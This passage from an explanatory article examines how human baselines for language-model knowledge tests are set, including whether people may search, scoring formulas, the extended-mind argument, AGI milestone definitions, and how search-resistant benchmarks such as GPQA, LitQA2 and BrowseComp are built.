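# Humans with search access as the baseline for judging language model knowledge

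## What is compared when a model is said to know more than a person

A large language model is a computer program trained on enormous quantities of text that can answer questions in ordinary language. To find out how much a model knows, researchers count its correct answers to a set of questions and compare that score with people's score on the same questions. The human score is called the baseline. Whether the model or the people score higher can depend on whether the people answered from memory, as in an exam, or had a search engine and an afternoon to use it.

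Claims that a model knows more than a person often don't specify whether the person can look things up. For example, an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the progress of AI, describes AI systems as "vastly more knowledgeable than even the most erudite human mathematicians", but the sentence doesn't specify whether the mathematicians can consult references. The essay is about how well people do at FrontierMath, a set of 300 mathematics problems, some of which Fields medallists find challenging. The claim is hard to dispute if the mathematicians have only their memory, because the problems range from number theory to differential geometry and nobody is familiar with the frontier of every field in between. It would need separate evidence if they had a search engine and a free week. The essay does specify the conditions for a contest that Epoch AI staged to obtain a human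 score. Contestants could use the internet and write code, but they could not contact anyone outside their team or use generative AI.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar claim when he told an interviewer that GPT-4 knows "hundreds of times more" than any single human (Fortune, 2023). He was comparing the number of connections in the model with the number in a brain, so he probably meant what each holds in memory, but a reader can't tell this from the remark alone.

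### What a model stores

According to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, developers begin training with a stage called pre-training, in which they run billions or trillions of examples through a network of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. When the network makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the next attempt is a little better.

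*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) describes how T5, a Google model, learned by filling gaps in sentences. One example is a line about President Franklin Roosevelt's birth in January 1882 with several words missing. After enough of this practice and some training on questions and answers, the model can produce the date when asked, although its weights contain no entry for Roosevelt that anyone could look up. Roberts and colleagues note that this training doesn't guarantee that a model learns any particular fact, and that it gives developers no direct way to correct or delete one. So when researchers call a model knowledgeable, they usually mean only that it tends to answer questions correctly.

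They measure that tendency with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key and a scoring rule, which both models and people can take. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), for example, has 142 questions about the rules that Australian clinicians must follow, such as which medicines the state subsidises and on what conditions. Each question has one verifiable answer, and a response counts as correct only if it matches the key exactly.

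### Closed-book and open-book answering

Roberts and colleagues borrowed the terms "closed-book" and "open-book" from school exams to describe two ways of taking such a test. In closed-book answering, the model receives only the question, while in open-book answering it can also use outside sources. The terms apply to people too. An unaided person answers closed-book, from memory and reasoning. A person with search access answers open-book and may use search engines, books and papers, but no language model unless the study's rules permit one.

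"Open-book" tests vary in how much help they give. An examiner might provide the paragraph that contains the answer, which makes it a reading test, or allow access to the whole web and leave the candidate to find the paragraph. *NanoKnow* (2026) similarly distinguishes two kinds of passage that a model might receive: a general text that happens to contain the answer, which is like a textbook, and a passage tailored to the question, which is like an answer booklet.

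Epstein had every model answer each question twice, first on its own and then with the governing clause of the rule supplied. He classed an error as a failure of recall if the model got the question right with the clause, and as a failure of reasoning if it was wrong both times. Ten of the models also answered with web search switched on. He notes that supplying the clause is the best case for retrieval, because a real product would have to find the clause first. The distinction between recall and reasoning also applies to people. A doctor who errs from memory but corrects herself with the guideline open had a gap in recall, and a search engine would have helped only if she had found the right page.

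Giving a model search access also changes what is tested, from a model to a system. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A search agent, a model that issues its own searches and reads the results before answering, is a system in this sense. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) compared five commercial models with and without their vendors' search tools. These tools differ between vendors, so the paper describes its comparison as one between products. The models were also instructed to search only for current information or for obscure facts they did not know. A model that was allowed to search may therefore not have done so, just as a person who is confident of an answer may not look it up.

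### The four comparisons

Either side may have search or go without, which makes four pairings.

| | Model answers closed-book | Model may search |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided person | Stored knowledge: which of them holds more in memory | Mostly the value of having sources at all |
| Searching person | Practical usefulness of the model's memory: whether asking the model beats looking the answer up | Skill at finding things and judging what turns up |

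When neither the model nor the person can search, the test is an ordinary exam that measures stored knowledge and whatever reasoning the questions require. Hinton's remark is a comparison of this kind.

If the person can search while the model answers from its weights, the comparison measures something practical, namely whether someone who needs an answer is more likely to get the right one by asking the model or by looking it up. The better choice also depends on speed, since a model may reply in seconds and a search may take an hour. A model that is only as accurate as a searching person could still be the better tool for someone in a hurry.

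When both the model and the person may search, memory matters less and skill at finding information matters more. Studies have set different conditions for this comparison. *CIVI* (2026), a test of civic information, gave its human participants unlimited time and let them use any search engine. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of Korean web-browsing questions, allowed conventional search engines and any public web page, barred ChatGPT and similar assistants, and limited people to 30 minutes per question. It cautions that its scores do not measure what people could do with unrestricted time, collaboration or specialised tools. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) gave people and search agents an identical search tool for an artificial collection of pages, with no access to the real web. This isolates how well each reads and weighs the same results, but it prevents people from using their normal search tools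 and habits. The paper presents the human score only as a check that the questions are solvable. A searching person's score therefore depends on the tools and time allowed, and a comparison that omits either is incomplete.

In this comparison, an agent that saw the answer in training can still get full marks without searching. *GISA* (2026) therefore includes a live subset of questions and warns that fixed ones risk measuring memorisation.

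The remaining comparison is between an unaided person and a model that can search. It favors the model, but it matches some real situations, such as a clinician who has no time to look anything up during a consultation. If the model scores higher, the result doesn't show how much of its lead came from training and how much from search, and the person might have found the same page if allowed to search.

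All four pairings compare a model's performance with a person's. An uplift study, as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it, instead gives some people access to a model and compares them with a baseline group, such as people with internet access but no AI. It measures how much the model improves people's work, and a model could improve it considerably even if it would not outperform anyone on its own.

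### Three formulas

Call the unaided person's score U, the searching person's score S and the model's score M, all on the same questions. The search gain is the number of points by which search raises the human score:

search gain = S − U

The share of the gap closed relates that gain to the model's lead over the unaided person:

share of the gap closed = (S − U) / (M − U)

On an invented test, people score 30% unaided and 50% with search, and a model scores 70%. Search adds 20 points to the human score, which closes half of the model's 40-point lead over unaided people. It would be correct to report that the model scored more than twice as well as people, based on the unaided score, or that it led people by 20 points, based on the score with search.

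The share of the gap closed by search is 0 when search does not help and 1 when the person with search matches the model. It is above 1 if the person with search outscores the model and below 0 if search lowers the person's score. The share depends heavily on the model's score, M. If the person scores 30% unaided (U) and 50% with search (S), the 20-point gain closes only a third of the gap to a model that scores 90%. The share becomes meaningless when the model barely leads the unaided person. With U at 30%, S at 34% and M at 32%, it is 2, even though the scores differ by only a few points. The gain and the share therefore need to appear together, with a note of whether M is the model's closed-book score or its score with search.

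Multiple-choice tests bring in a further complication, because a guesser gets some answers right. As *FactoryBench* (2026) explains, a score of 0.5 demonstrates nothing where guessing would yield a half, and does demonstrate something where guessing would yield a quarter. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading the quality of benchmarks, accordingly awards points to those whose developers state the score that random answers would earn. The usual remedy is to rescale:

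chance-corrected accuracy = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Guessing now scores 0 on average, and answering every question correctly scores 1. If the questions in the invented test have four options each, chance is 25%, and the unaided person's 30% becomes (30 − 25)/75, or about 7%. The searching person's 50% becomes 33%, and the model's 70% becomes 60%. The unaided person's original score was a little under half the model's, but her corrected score is a ninth of it. Even the corrected score may overstate her knowledge. On a hundred such questions, pure guessing differs from 25% by more than four points about one time in three, so a score of 30% is weak evidence of any knowledge.

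The gain from search also grows, from 20 points to about 27. The share of the gap that search closes stays at one half, because the correction subtracts the same amount from all three scores and divides them by the same number, and both operations cancel out of the ratio.

They cancel only if every question has the same chance level. On a test that mixes formats, the scorer has to correct each question separately and then average, as Epstein does and as *MuseBench* (2026) does for questions with varying numbers of options. A right answer then scores 1, while a wrong one scores minus a third with four options and minus 1 with two. Changing a wrong answer to a right one therefore adds 2 on a yes-or-no question but only 1 on a free-text question that nobody could guess. If search helps people mostly on one format, the correction will also shift the share.

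No formula corrects for a difference in how people and models treat questions they cannot answer. Epstein records refusals separately from confident mistakes, though neither earns a mark for accuracy. On a four-option test, a model that always guesses gains an average of a quarter of a mark for each question it knows nothing about, while a person who leaves such questions blank gains none.

### Who the person is

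The letters U and S also don't distinguish domain experts from skilled non-experts. A domain expert is trained in the field of the question, such as a virologist answering a question about viruses. A skilled non-expert has advanced training in another field. A physicist, for example, can follow a scientific paper but may not know which paper to look for or whether to believe it. A virology test could use either, and a model that outscores a physicist with search access may still score lower than a virologist answering from memory.

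A group of experts is a third possible baseline, and the hardest to define. For example, a test might have equal numbers of questions from ten fields, and ten experts might each score 80% in their own field and 30% in the other nine, or 35% overall. A model that scores 70% in every field has twice each expert's overall score, but it scores lower than each expert in that expert's own field. It also scores lower than the group if the experts pass every question to the colleague whose field it is, since the group then scores 80%. If a search engine raised the experts' scores to 50% outside their own fields and left them unchanged inside, each expert's overall score would rise to 53%, about halfway to the model's, and the group's score would stay at 80%.

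In its mathematics contest, Epoch AI sorted about forty strong undergraduates and subject experts into eight teams and gave them four and a half hours for 23 problems. It deliberately favoured the people by picking problems that either needed little background or suited the experts who had come, because it wanted to compare reasoning more than breadth of knowledge. Even so, no team had an expert for each of the four advanced subjects. The human score could be the average over the teams, which understates what a fully staffed team would do. Or it could be the proportion of problems that at least one team solved, which gives people eight attempts at every problem where the model gets one. If eight teams each had an independent 20% chance of solving any given problem, the average would be 20%, and the proportion solved by at least one team would be about 83%. To submit a single set of answers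 that scored 83%, the teams would need some way of telling which of their eight answers to each problem was right.

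## Whether the person should be allowed to search

Researchers who use people as a baseline have to decide whether to let them search the web. Those against it argue that the model isn't looking anything up either, and that the test should measure what each has stored. Those in favor reply that hardly anyone who needs an answer at work relies on memory alone. Much of the disagreement comes from wanting the score for different purposes, but some of the arguments also prove less than people think.

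### The case for answering from memory

The simplest argument for the unaided baseline is that if the model has to answer from its weights, it is only fair that the person answer from memory. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people, also recommends testing both under the same conditions, including the same access to external tools.

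Fairness in this sense doesn't require an unaided baseline, though, because giving both sides a search engine is just as equal as giving it to neither. It only rules out pairings in which one side can search and the other can't. Justifying a closed-book test takes a further premise, that stored knowledge is what's worth measuring.

Burnell and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong without that restriction. If evaluators want to test a system's memory for historical events but the system can search the internet, they measure only how well it searches. The same is true of people. A historian and a bank clerk may both give the correct date of a treaty after thirty seconds online, and evaluators can't tell from their scores that the historian already knew it.

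Already knowing a fact is useful even when anyone can find it in thirty seconds, because people can only search for what they think to look for. A mathematician who remembers a theorem from a distant field may notice that it solves her problem, while a colleague who has never heard of it has no reason to search for it. Tests of isolated facts capture little of this advantage, even when taken without search, because they measure how many facts someone remembers, and each question already shows the person what to look up.

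### Whether a trained model is unaided

Some people would dispute that the model answers without help, because its developers trained it on a large part of what people have written down. They can argue that this training is like having those texts available during the test, and that a fair comparison would let the person consult them too.

Language models are trained on far more text than a person reads in a lifetime. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for two hours every day reads about 11 million words a year, or about 660 million in sixty years. A training set of a trillion words would be about 1,500 times as long.

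Even so, a model can't consult its training text the way a person with search access can. Training leaves gaps, as Roberts and colleagues noted, and these lead to errors that a person who could look up the answer would be unlikely to make. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of that year, 9 of 10 points for general knowledge but none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model produces as if it had recalled them. One of their sample prompts is a question about the key strategy of Napoleon's South African campaign. He never fought one, as anyone with an encyclopaedia could check.

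Like language models, people learn from text before a closed-book exam, and examiners don't deduct marks from candidates who have read more. By that standard the model is unaided, since it gets no help once the question arrives. A sceptic can still use the difference in reading to challenge the claim that the model learns better than a person. If it outscores someone from memory after reading a thousand times as much, it has more in memory, but the score isn't evidence that it learns better.

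The objection is also a reason to compare the model with a person who can search. She can reach much of the material the model was trained on. She does so after seeing the question, so she can look for exactly what she needs, including pages that appeared after training ended. The model went through far more of the material, but in advance and without knowing what anyone would ask. The material available to each isn't identical, because developers may have trained on books that she can't open, and she may subscribe to journals that they left out.

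### The case for letting people search

The usual argument for letting the person search is that people look things up in practice. A lawyer who needs to know a filing deadline, for example, searches for it. If a model beats her when she has to answer from memory, her firm still doesn't know whether buying the model would change anything. To find out, the firm would have to compare the model with a lawyer who can search.

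The firm would also have to weigh the model's accuracy against the time it saves. Treat S and M, the scores of the searching person and the model, as chances of a correct answer. Suppose a mistake costs L, a search takes time worth c, and the model's reply is almost free. The expected cost of searching is (1 − S)L + c, and the expected cost of asking the model is (1 − M)L. Asking the model is therefore cheaper when

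(S − M) × L < c

If the lawyer is right 90% of the time after a half-hour search that costs $30 of her time, and the model is right 80% of the time, the model is the better choice whenever a mistake would cost less than $300. The model could therefore be less accurate than she is and still replace most of her minor searches, but it would be a poor substitute where a mistake would be expensive. This calculation also assumes that her mistakes and the model's are equally easy to catch. They may not be, because a search usually leaves her with a source that someone else can check, unlike a model's answer given without sources.

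Comparing a model with a person who can search doesn't by itself show whether the model adds anything to what people already have, though people sometimes claim that only this comparison can. Suppose a searching person answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a model answers 60. If the model's 60 all fall among her 80, it adds nothing. If they include 15 of the 20 she missed, together they can get 95 right, provided she can tell when to prefer the model's answer. The totals are the same in both cases, so a researcher has to look at which questions each got right.

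Another weakness of appealing to how people really work is that the same argument would allow more than search engines. People at work also ask colleagues, which is why Microsoft has asked whether to compare a diagnostic model with one doctor or with a hospital team. Many also ask language models, so a fully realistic baseline in 2026 would include what the researcher wants to compare with people. She therefore has to decide which aids to allow, and she can't do so on the basis of realism alone.

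### A notebook as part of memory

Both cases assume that there is an important difference between remembering something and looking it up. The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that in some circumstances there isn't.

Clark and Chalmers begin with Tetris, a computer game about fitting falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in her head (about a second) or press a button to rotate it on the screen (about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button). Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit at all. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They take it as clear that the implant's rotations would be part of her thinking. The button does the same job, so they conclude that using it is part of her thinking too. Objecting that the button is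 outside her skull assumes the point in dispute, which is whether thinking can extend beyond the skull.

Clark and Chalmers argue that the same reasoning applies to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as her memory guides hers. If he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have walked there instead, even if his brain were otherwise exactly the same.

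One objection is that the real mind consists of what a person can take anywhere, whereas Otto might lose his notebook. Clark and Chalmers agree that these portable abilities are interesting, but reply that belief only requires the information to be there normally when the person needs it. They add that drink or surgery could also cut Inga off from her memories. Another objection is that Otto has to read his notebook while Inga simply remembers. They answer that this assumes the notebook is outside Otto's mind, which is again the point in dispute. They also give the example of the Terminator, a film robot whose memories appear as text in his field of view. It would be odd to say that he doesn't remember things because he reads them.

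Later critics argued that symbols in the brain may have a meaning of their own, whereas ink has only the meaning that readers give it. Otto's brain also seems to have final control over what he does. And notebooks and brains may have too little in common for a single science to cover both. This last objection has some force for testing. Inga might confuse two similar addresses, while an entry in Otto's notebook stays as he wrote it until he loses the page. An evaluator who wants to predict a person's mistakes needs to know whether the person used a brain or a notebook, even if both count as memory.

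Accepting the argument about Otto doesn't make the whole internet part of a searcher's memory. Clark and Chalmers identify four features that make his case persuasive: he rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at its contents, he trusts them automatically, and he wrote them down because he already accepted them. They are unsure whether the last is essential. They expect the internet to fail several of these tests unless the user is unusually reliant on computers, good with them and trusting.

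Smartphones have since made constant, easy access to information common. But a person who finds a page for the first time hasn't previously accepted its contents, and a careful searcher doesn't trust it automatically. By these criteria, reading more critically weakens her claim to have already known what she finds.

The argument therefore supports letting people bring their own notes more strongly than it supports letting them search the web. A virologist's folder of annotated papers resembles Otto's notebook much more closely than a web page she finds during the test does. A test that allowed only the folder would give a baseline between those for unaided people and people who can search. A researcher might still want her score without the folder, just as Otto's doctor might want to test what he remembers without his notebook.

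### How searching affects people's sense of what they know

People are poor at telling what they know from what they can look up online. In a series of nine experiments, the psychologists Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found that people who had searched online for explanations later rated themselves as better able to explain unrelated matters. According to PsyPost's *Searching the Internet inflates estimates of internal knowledge* (2015), the effect persisted even when the searches failed. It shrank or disappeared when the experimenters supplied a link or when the questions were autobiographical. This suggests that searching itself inflates people's ratings more than the information they find does.

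Eliseev and Marsh (2023) reproduced the effect across four experiments in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*. People who searched for explanations rated their own ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching.

A higher rating may be accurate, and Fisher and colleagues didn't test whether the searchers could answer the later questions. Adrian Ward came closer to settling this. PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* describes an experiment in which he had people answer ten general-knowledge questions, either on their own or with Google, and then rate their own abilities. The Google users were more confident in their own memory and in their ability to find things. In another experiment, people who had used Google on one test predicted they would do better than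 the others on a second test with no outside help, but they did no better, The Psychologist reports.

Ward concludes that human thinking is often a joint product of the mind and outside sources, which is close to Clark and Chalmers's view. His participants seem to have felt that the knowledge was theirs, but they had no advantage once they couldn't use Google. A feeling of knowing something is therefore poor evidence that one could answer without search. This doesn't refute the extended-mind argument, since Clark and Chalmers's Otto would also do badly without his notebook.

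The unaided score has to come from a test, because people asked after a search how much they already knew would probably overestimate it. It is safer to test people before they search, or to test a separate group that doesn't search. The same bias may affect the wider debate, because someone who searches all day could easily overrate how well she would do from memory against a model.

### What milestone definitions allow

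Researchers have proposed several definitions of the point at which AI catches up with people, and these treat tools differently.

In 2016, AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, asked experts when they expected "high-level machine intelligence". It defined this as the point "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told respondents to ignore advantages that come simply from being human, such as being eligible for a jury. The questionnaire in AI Impacts (2022) keeps the phrase "unaided machines".

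This definition requires the machine to be unaided, whereas most tests of knowledge require that of the person. "Unaided" here most naturally means without human help, since the wording doesn't bar the machine from using the internet. It also doesn't bar the workers from using reference books or search engines. On a plain reading, then, a machine that may search has to outperform a worker who may search, and at lower cost. A respondent who took "unaided" to mean closed-book would have been forecasting a harder milestone.

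The "Levels of AGI" framework by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grades systems by comparison with skilled adults. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can match people across the whole range of mental tasks. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The framework judges systems by what they can do, not how they do it, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

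Judging a system by its results fits well with letting it search, but its percentile among skilled adults is undefined until someone decides what those adults may use. Suppose that on some test they score between 20% and 40% from memory and between 45% and 65% with a search engine. A model that scores 42% would be "Superhuman" on that test if the adults worked from memory, because it outperforms all of them, but not even "Competent" if they could search, because it outperforms none of them.

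Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris, fill this gap by requiring that the person and the system have equal tools. They prefer to test a whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people will use and outsiders often can't separate the parts. They admit that this is like concluding that a calculator makes someone more intelligent.

Hendrycks and colleagues are much less willing to credit tools. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they divide this into ten equally weighted abilities. GPT-5 scored 57% overall. When a system relies on external search to make up for unreliable recall, they call it a "capability contortion", meaning that a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. Search hides both the system's trouble retrieving what it learned in training and its lack of a lasting memory that grows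 with experience. GPT-5 scored zero on such memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues' position is closer than it may seem to Clark and Chalmers's conclusion about Otto, a person whose notebook makes up for a failing memory. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that AI systems lack a persistent store of their own that they can update. Unlike a search engine, Otto's notebook is such a store.

Their standard for knowledge is also modest. It covers what most well-educated people know or have at least come across, such as which continent desertification threatens most, but not everything they know collectively. An educated adult would probably gain little from searching on such questions. A model that had also mastered a thousand specialist fields would earn no extra points, even though breadth may be its greatest advantage. A high score therefore can't show that a model knows more than a person.

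*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also doesn't specify whether performance in response to a prompt is enough, and argues that an explicit statement would remove the ambiguity. Stating what the person and the model may each consult would be just as useful.

### Measuring people who work with a model

All of these definitions set machines against people. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) that researchers should shift their attention to what people and AI achieve together. They reason that benchmarks influence what developers build, so contests between AI alone and people alone encourage systems that replace human workers. Such contests also give little credit for asking a clarifying question or admitting uncertainty, which a good collaborator has to do. The paper cites work by Bansal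 and colleagues showing that maximising a model's accuracy can make a human-AI team less effective, because people struggle to predict how a very complex model will behave.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that involving people is slow and expensive. They would keep cheap standalone tests for basic screening, use simulated users while developers refine a system, and save trials with real participants mainly for systems close to deployment.

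As in an uplift study, the quantity of interest is how much the model adds to people's work. If people score S with a search engine alone and T when they may also use the model, the model adds T − S. Its lead over people with search alone is M − S, where M is the model's own score. Suppose S is 50%. Model A scores 80% on its own, but people who use it reach only 65%, because they can't tell its mistakes from its correct answers and often overrule it when it is right. Model B scores 70% on its own and flags its uncertain answers, and people who use it reach 75%. Model B therefore adds 25 points and model A only 15, even though model A has more knowledge.

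Kulveit and colleagues accept the distinction. They say standalone evaluation answers a different question, but object that the field often treats that question as the only one worth asking. A hospital choosing software has good reason to care mainly about T − S. Comparing how much virology a model and a virologist have stored requires M and U, their respective closed-book scores, which a trial of the two working together would not measure.

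Researchers who measure teams still have to choose a human baseline. Kulveit and colleagues want to know whether a team can do what neither partner could do alone, which requires a score for people alone, either with or without search. If the people in the example score 30% from memory and the researcher uses that figure as the baseline, model B appears to add 45 points, even though a search engine would have added 20 of them.

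## How questions are made hard to answer by searching

When people may use a search engine, many questions stop being useful for comparing them with a model. Almost anyone with a phone can find the capital of Peru, so a model that knows it has no advantage over them. People who write tests for language models therefore look for questions that ordinary searching doesn't quickly answer, usually called "Google-proof". The label covers several ways of writing and checking questions, and two tests that carry it can be hard for quite different reasons.

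### Questions that searching non-experts get wrong

The label "Google-proof" comes from GPQA, *A Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark*. David Rein and colleagues had specialists in biology, physics and chemistry write difficult multiple-choice questions. Two other specialists in the same field and three skilled non-experts from other fields then tried to answer each question. The non-experts could use the whole web and earned a bonus for correct answers.

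Domain experts answered 65% of the questions correctly, according to Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, an entry in a library of ready-made tests for models. The non-experts scored 34%, although they spent more than half an hour on the average question. Guessing alone yields 25%. Corrected for chance, the scores are:

experts: (65 − 25) / (100 − 25) ≈ 53%

non-experts: (34 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 12%

The non-experts' raw score was about half the experts', but after correcting for guessing it was less than a quarter. If people either know an answer or pick at random, a non-expert who faces 100 of these questions knows 12 and guesses the other 88, getting 22 of those right, so nearly two-thirds of her correct answers are luck. Real people can often rule out an option or two without knowing the answer, which improves their guesses, so even 12% may overstate how many answers she found.

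Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page that tracks models' results, gives the non-experts' score with web access (34%) but not without it, so the gain from searching is unknown. It was probably at most 9 points, since guessing alone would have scored about 25%. The gain could be larger only if the wrong options were so tempting that the non-experts would have scored below chance without the web. Searching may also have added nothing, if their general scientific training was enough to raise their score to 34%.

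The trial is better evidence about the whole set than about any one question. If searching doesn't help with a question, three non-experts who guess among four options will all be wrong only 42% of the time (0.75³), so a rule that every non-expert must fail would remove most of the questions it was meant to keep. The rule would also keep some questions it was meant to remove. If a quarter of non-experts could find the answer by searching and the rest guessed, all three would still be wrong almost one time in five.

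The experts' answers help check that each question has a right answer. When an expert disagrees with the writer, either the expert made a mistake or the question is flawed. Experts agreed with the writer 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes, so up to about a quarter of the questions that Rein and colleagues collected may have been flawed. They later selected a subset called Diamond, with 198 questions on which both experts agreed with the writer, or one agreed and the other had clearly made a mistake.

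Diamond is the version that developers usually report, and Artificial Analysis says that experts score 65% on it and non-experts with search access score 34%. But the 65% is the experts' score on all the questions that Rein and colleagues collected, including ones they later dropped. They chose the Diamond questions partly because experts had answered them correctly, so experts must have scored above 65% on Diamond unless a great many of its questions were included despite a wrong answer from one expert. The top model on Artificial Analysis' list, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scores 96.3% on Diamond, and comparing that with 65% probably exaggerates its lead over experts.

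If a set of questions passes this trial, people with advanced training in another field usually can't answer them with half an hour and access to the web. The answers may still be on the web.

### Why a search can fail

A non-expert may give up on a question after half an hour for any of three reasons, and the term "Google-proof" covers all of them.

A person with search access may fail to answer a question because she never finds the fact. For example, the year a village first installed street lamps might appear only in a scanned parish newsletter. Anyone who had the page could answer the question, but almost nobody will find that page.

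An astronomer searching for the answer to a question about protein chemistry may find it and not understand it. A paper might state the answer in its second paragraph, but in terms she doesn't know. This also makes the answer harder to find, because she may not recognise the right page when she opens it.

A question may also be hard to answer by searching because nobody has written down the answer. The searcher can look up every fact and formula she needs, but she still has to combine them correctly. For example, she can find the relevant physics in a textbook, but she has to work out for herself how a particular engine burn changes a particular spacecraft's orbit.

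Epstein's method with models, supplying the governing passage and asking again, would help separate these problems in people. Suppose non-experts score 35% with a search engine, 55% when the examiner hands them the right page, and 65% when a specialist also explains what the page means without answering the question. Difficulty in finding the page then accounts for 20 points and difficulty in understanding it for 10. The remaining 35 points are lost to difficulty in working out the answer or to errors in the answer key. This division would be far more informative than a single score, though it is rough, because when a page is both hard to find and hard to understand, handing it to people doesn't help until someone also explains it.

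The distinction matters to anyone who uses the scores, because each difficulty has a different remedy. A better search engine helps people find the right page, and an hour with a patient specialist helps them understand it, but neither helps much with the other problem. If the answer has to be derived, the searcher needs skill and time, and web access may hardly matter.

### Answers buried in scientific papers

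LitQA2 is a set of 248 multiple-choice biology questions meant to be hard mainly because their answers are hard to find. *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes how each question writer chose a paper from the previous 36 months and asked about an obscure intermediate finding, something the researchers established on the way to their main result. The answer had to be in the body of the paper and not in the title or abstract, the one-paragraph summary that most literature searches display. Ideally, it would appear nowhere else in the scientific literature.

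Writers were also supposed to make each question require some reasoning about the paper, so that no one could answer by copying a sentence from it. They took the wrong options from the same context. If the right answer was a gene, for example, the wrong options could be other genes the paper discussed, so a reader who found the right paper but only skimmed it might still choose wrongly.

Question writers periodically tried their drafts on ChatGPT to check that models couldn't already answer them easily. They often searched Google Scholar for the key statement and reworded the question if the statement came up immediately. The team then dropped any question that an AI system or a human annotator answered from a source other than the intended paper.

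This last rule helps examiners tell a real find from a lucky guess. If only one paper contains the answer, they can check whether a system cited the paper that the question's writer used. But nobody can show that a fact appears only once in millions of papers, only that the people and systems who tried didn't find a second source. Skarlinski and colleagues found that their search agent, PaperQA2, sometimes answered correctly without citing the intended paper. They suggest that it had found the same information elsewhere, or enough to rule out the other options, or enough to risk a guess.

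Their experiments with PaperQA2 also suggest that finding the right passage is a large part of what makes the questions hard. The agent can look at what a search returned, change its keywords and try again. A version that had to search, read and answer in a fixed order was significantly less accurate, which they attribute to its finding fewer of the right papers. Better software for extracting text from the papers made no significant difference, and they think this is because a question often needs only one passage.

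PaperQA2 has a language model summarise each passage and rate its relevance before the final answer. With a strong model doing this, accuracy rose well above what the agent managed without summaries, but with weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, it fell below that level. Skarlinski and colleagues infer that summarising helps only once a system reaches some threshold of comprehension. If they are right, LitQA2 tests understanding as well as search, at least for software. This may not hold for people, though biologists who had a week and their institutions' journal subscriptions got only about two-thirds of the answers right.

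LitQA2 also lets people answer "insufficient information", which is the correct response for some questions. On GPQA as it is usually scored, a searcher who has found nothing might as well guess. On LitQA2 she can choose this option instead, and the examiner can count wrong answers separately from declined questions.

### Questions written backwards

Unlike most quiz writers, the people who wrote BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about entertainment, science, history and other subjects, started with the answer. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes the procedure. The writer picks a person, place or thing, lists properties that together apply to nothing else, and asks the solver to identify it from them. In one example, the solver has to name a short-lived 1990s television series with one actor who was born in Tennessee, another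 who was an immigrant from the Caribbean, and a third whose father spent more than three decades in law enforcement.

This question is easy to understand but hard to answer by searching, because each clue applies to a great many people and no page is likely to mention all the clues together. Suppose there were 1,000 short-lived series in that decade with six main actors each. Someone who read every actor's biography, at a minute apiece, would need 100 hours. Someone who had been told the title could confirm it in six minutes. A good searcher would start with the rarest clue and need much less than 100 hours, but finding the answer would still take far longer than checking it.

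This advantage would mostly disappear if the question came with four options, because the solver would no longer have to find the series and could check the casts of all four in under half an hour. The options on a GPQA question likewise give non-experts something to search for, which makes their 34% accuracy more striking.

BrowseComp's question writers made sure that another person couldn't answer each question within ten minutes. They also confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's search agent, Deep Research, failed on it. Ten minutes is a short limit, and the check alone doesn't show how much time people need, because a question passes whether it takes fifteen minutes or a week. In GPQA, three non-experts had tried each question, each spending about three times as long on it.

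The question writer knows that her series fits the clues, but to be certain that no other series does, she would have to do the exhaustive search that makes the question hard. A solver may therefore find a different series that fits every clue and still be marked wrong.

Allabadi and colleagues tested search resistance with an open-source agent, Open Deep Research, which turns the question into a single query, opens the top result and answers from that page. It got none of 60 BrowseComp questions right. They then rebuilt it to break the question into parts, search for each part and use what it found to propose further searches. The new version answered 6 of the 60 correctly. Commercial systems from Anthropic and Google also scored zero on those questions, so in 2025 the problem wasn't confined to simple agents. BrowseComp had meanwhile reported about 50% on the full set for a specialised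 system that used a great deal of computing power, so at least about half of the answers could be found.

### Questions that current models get wrong

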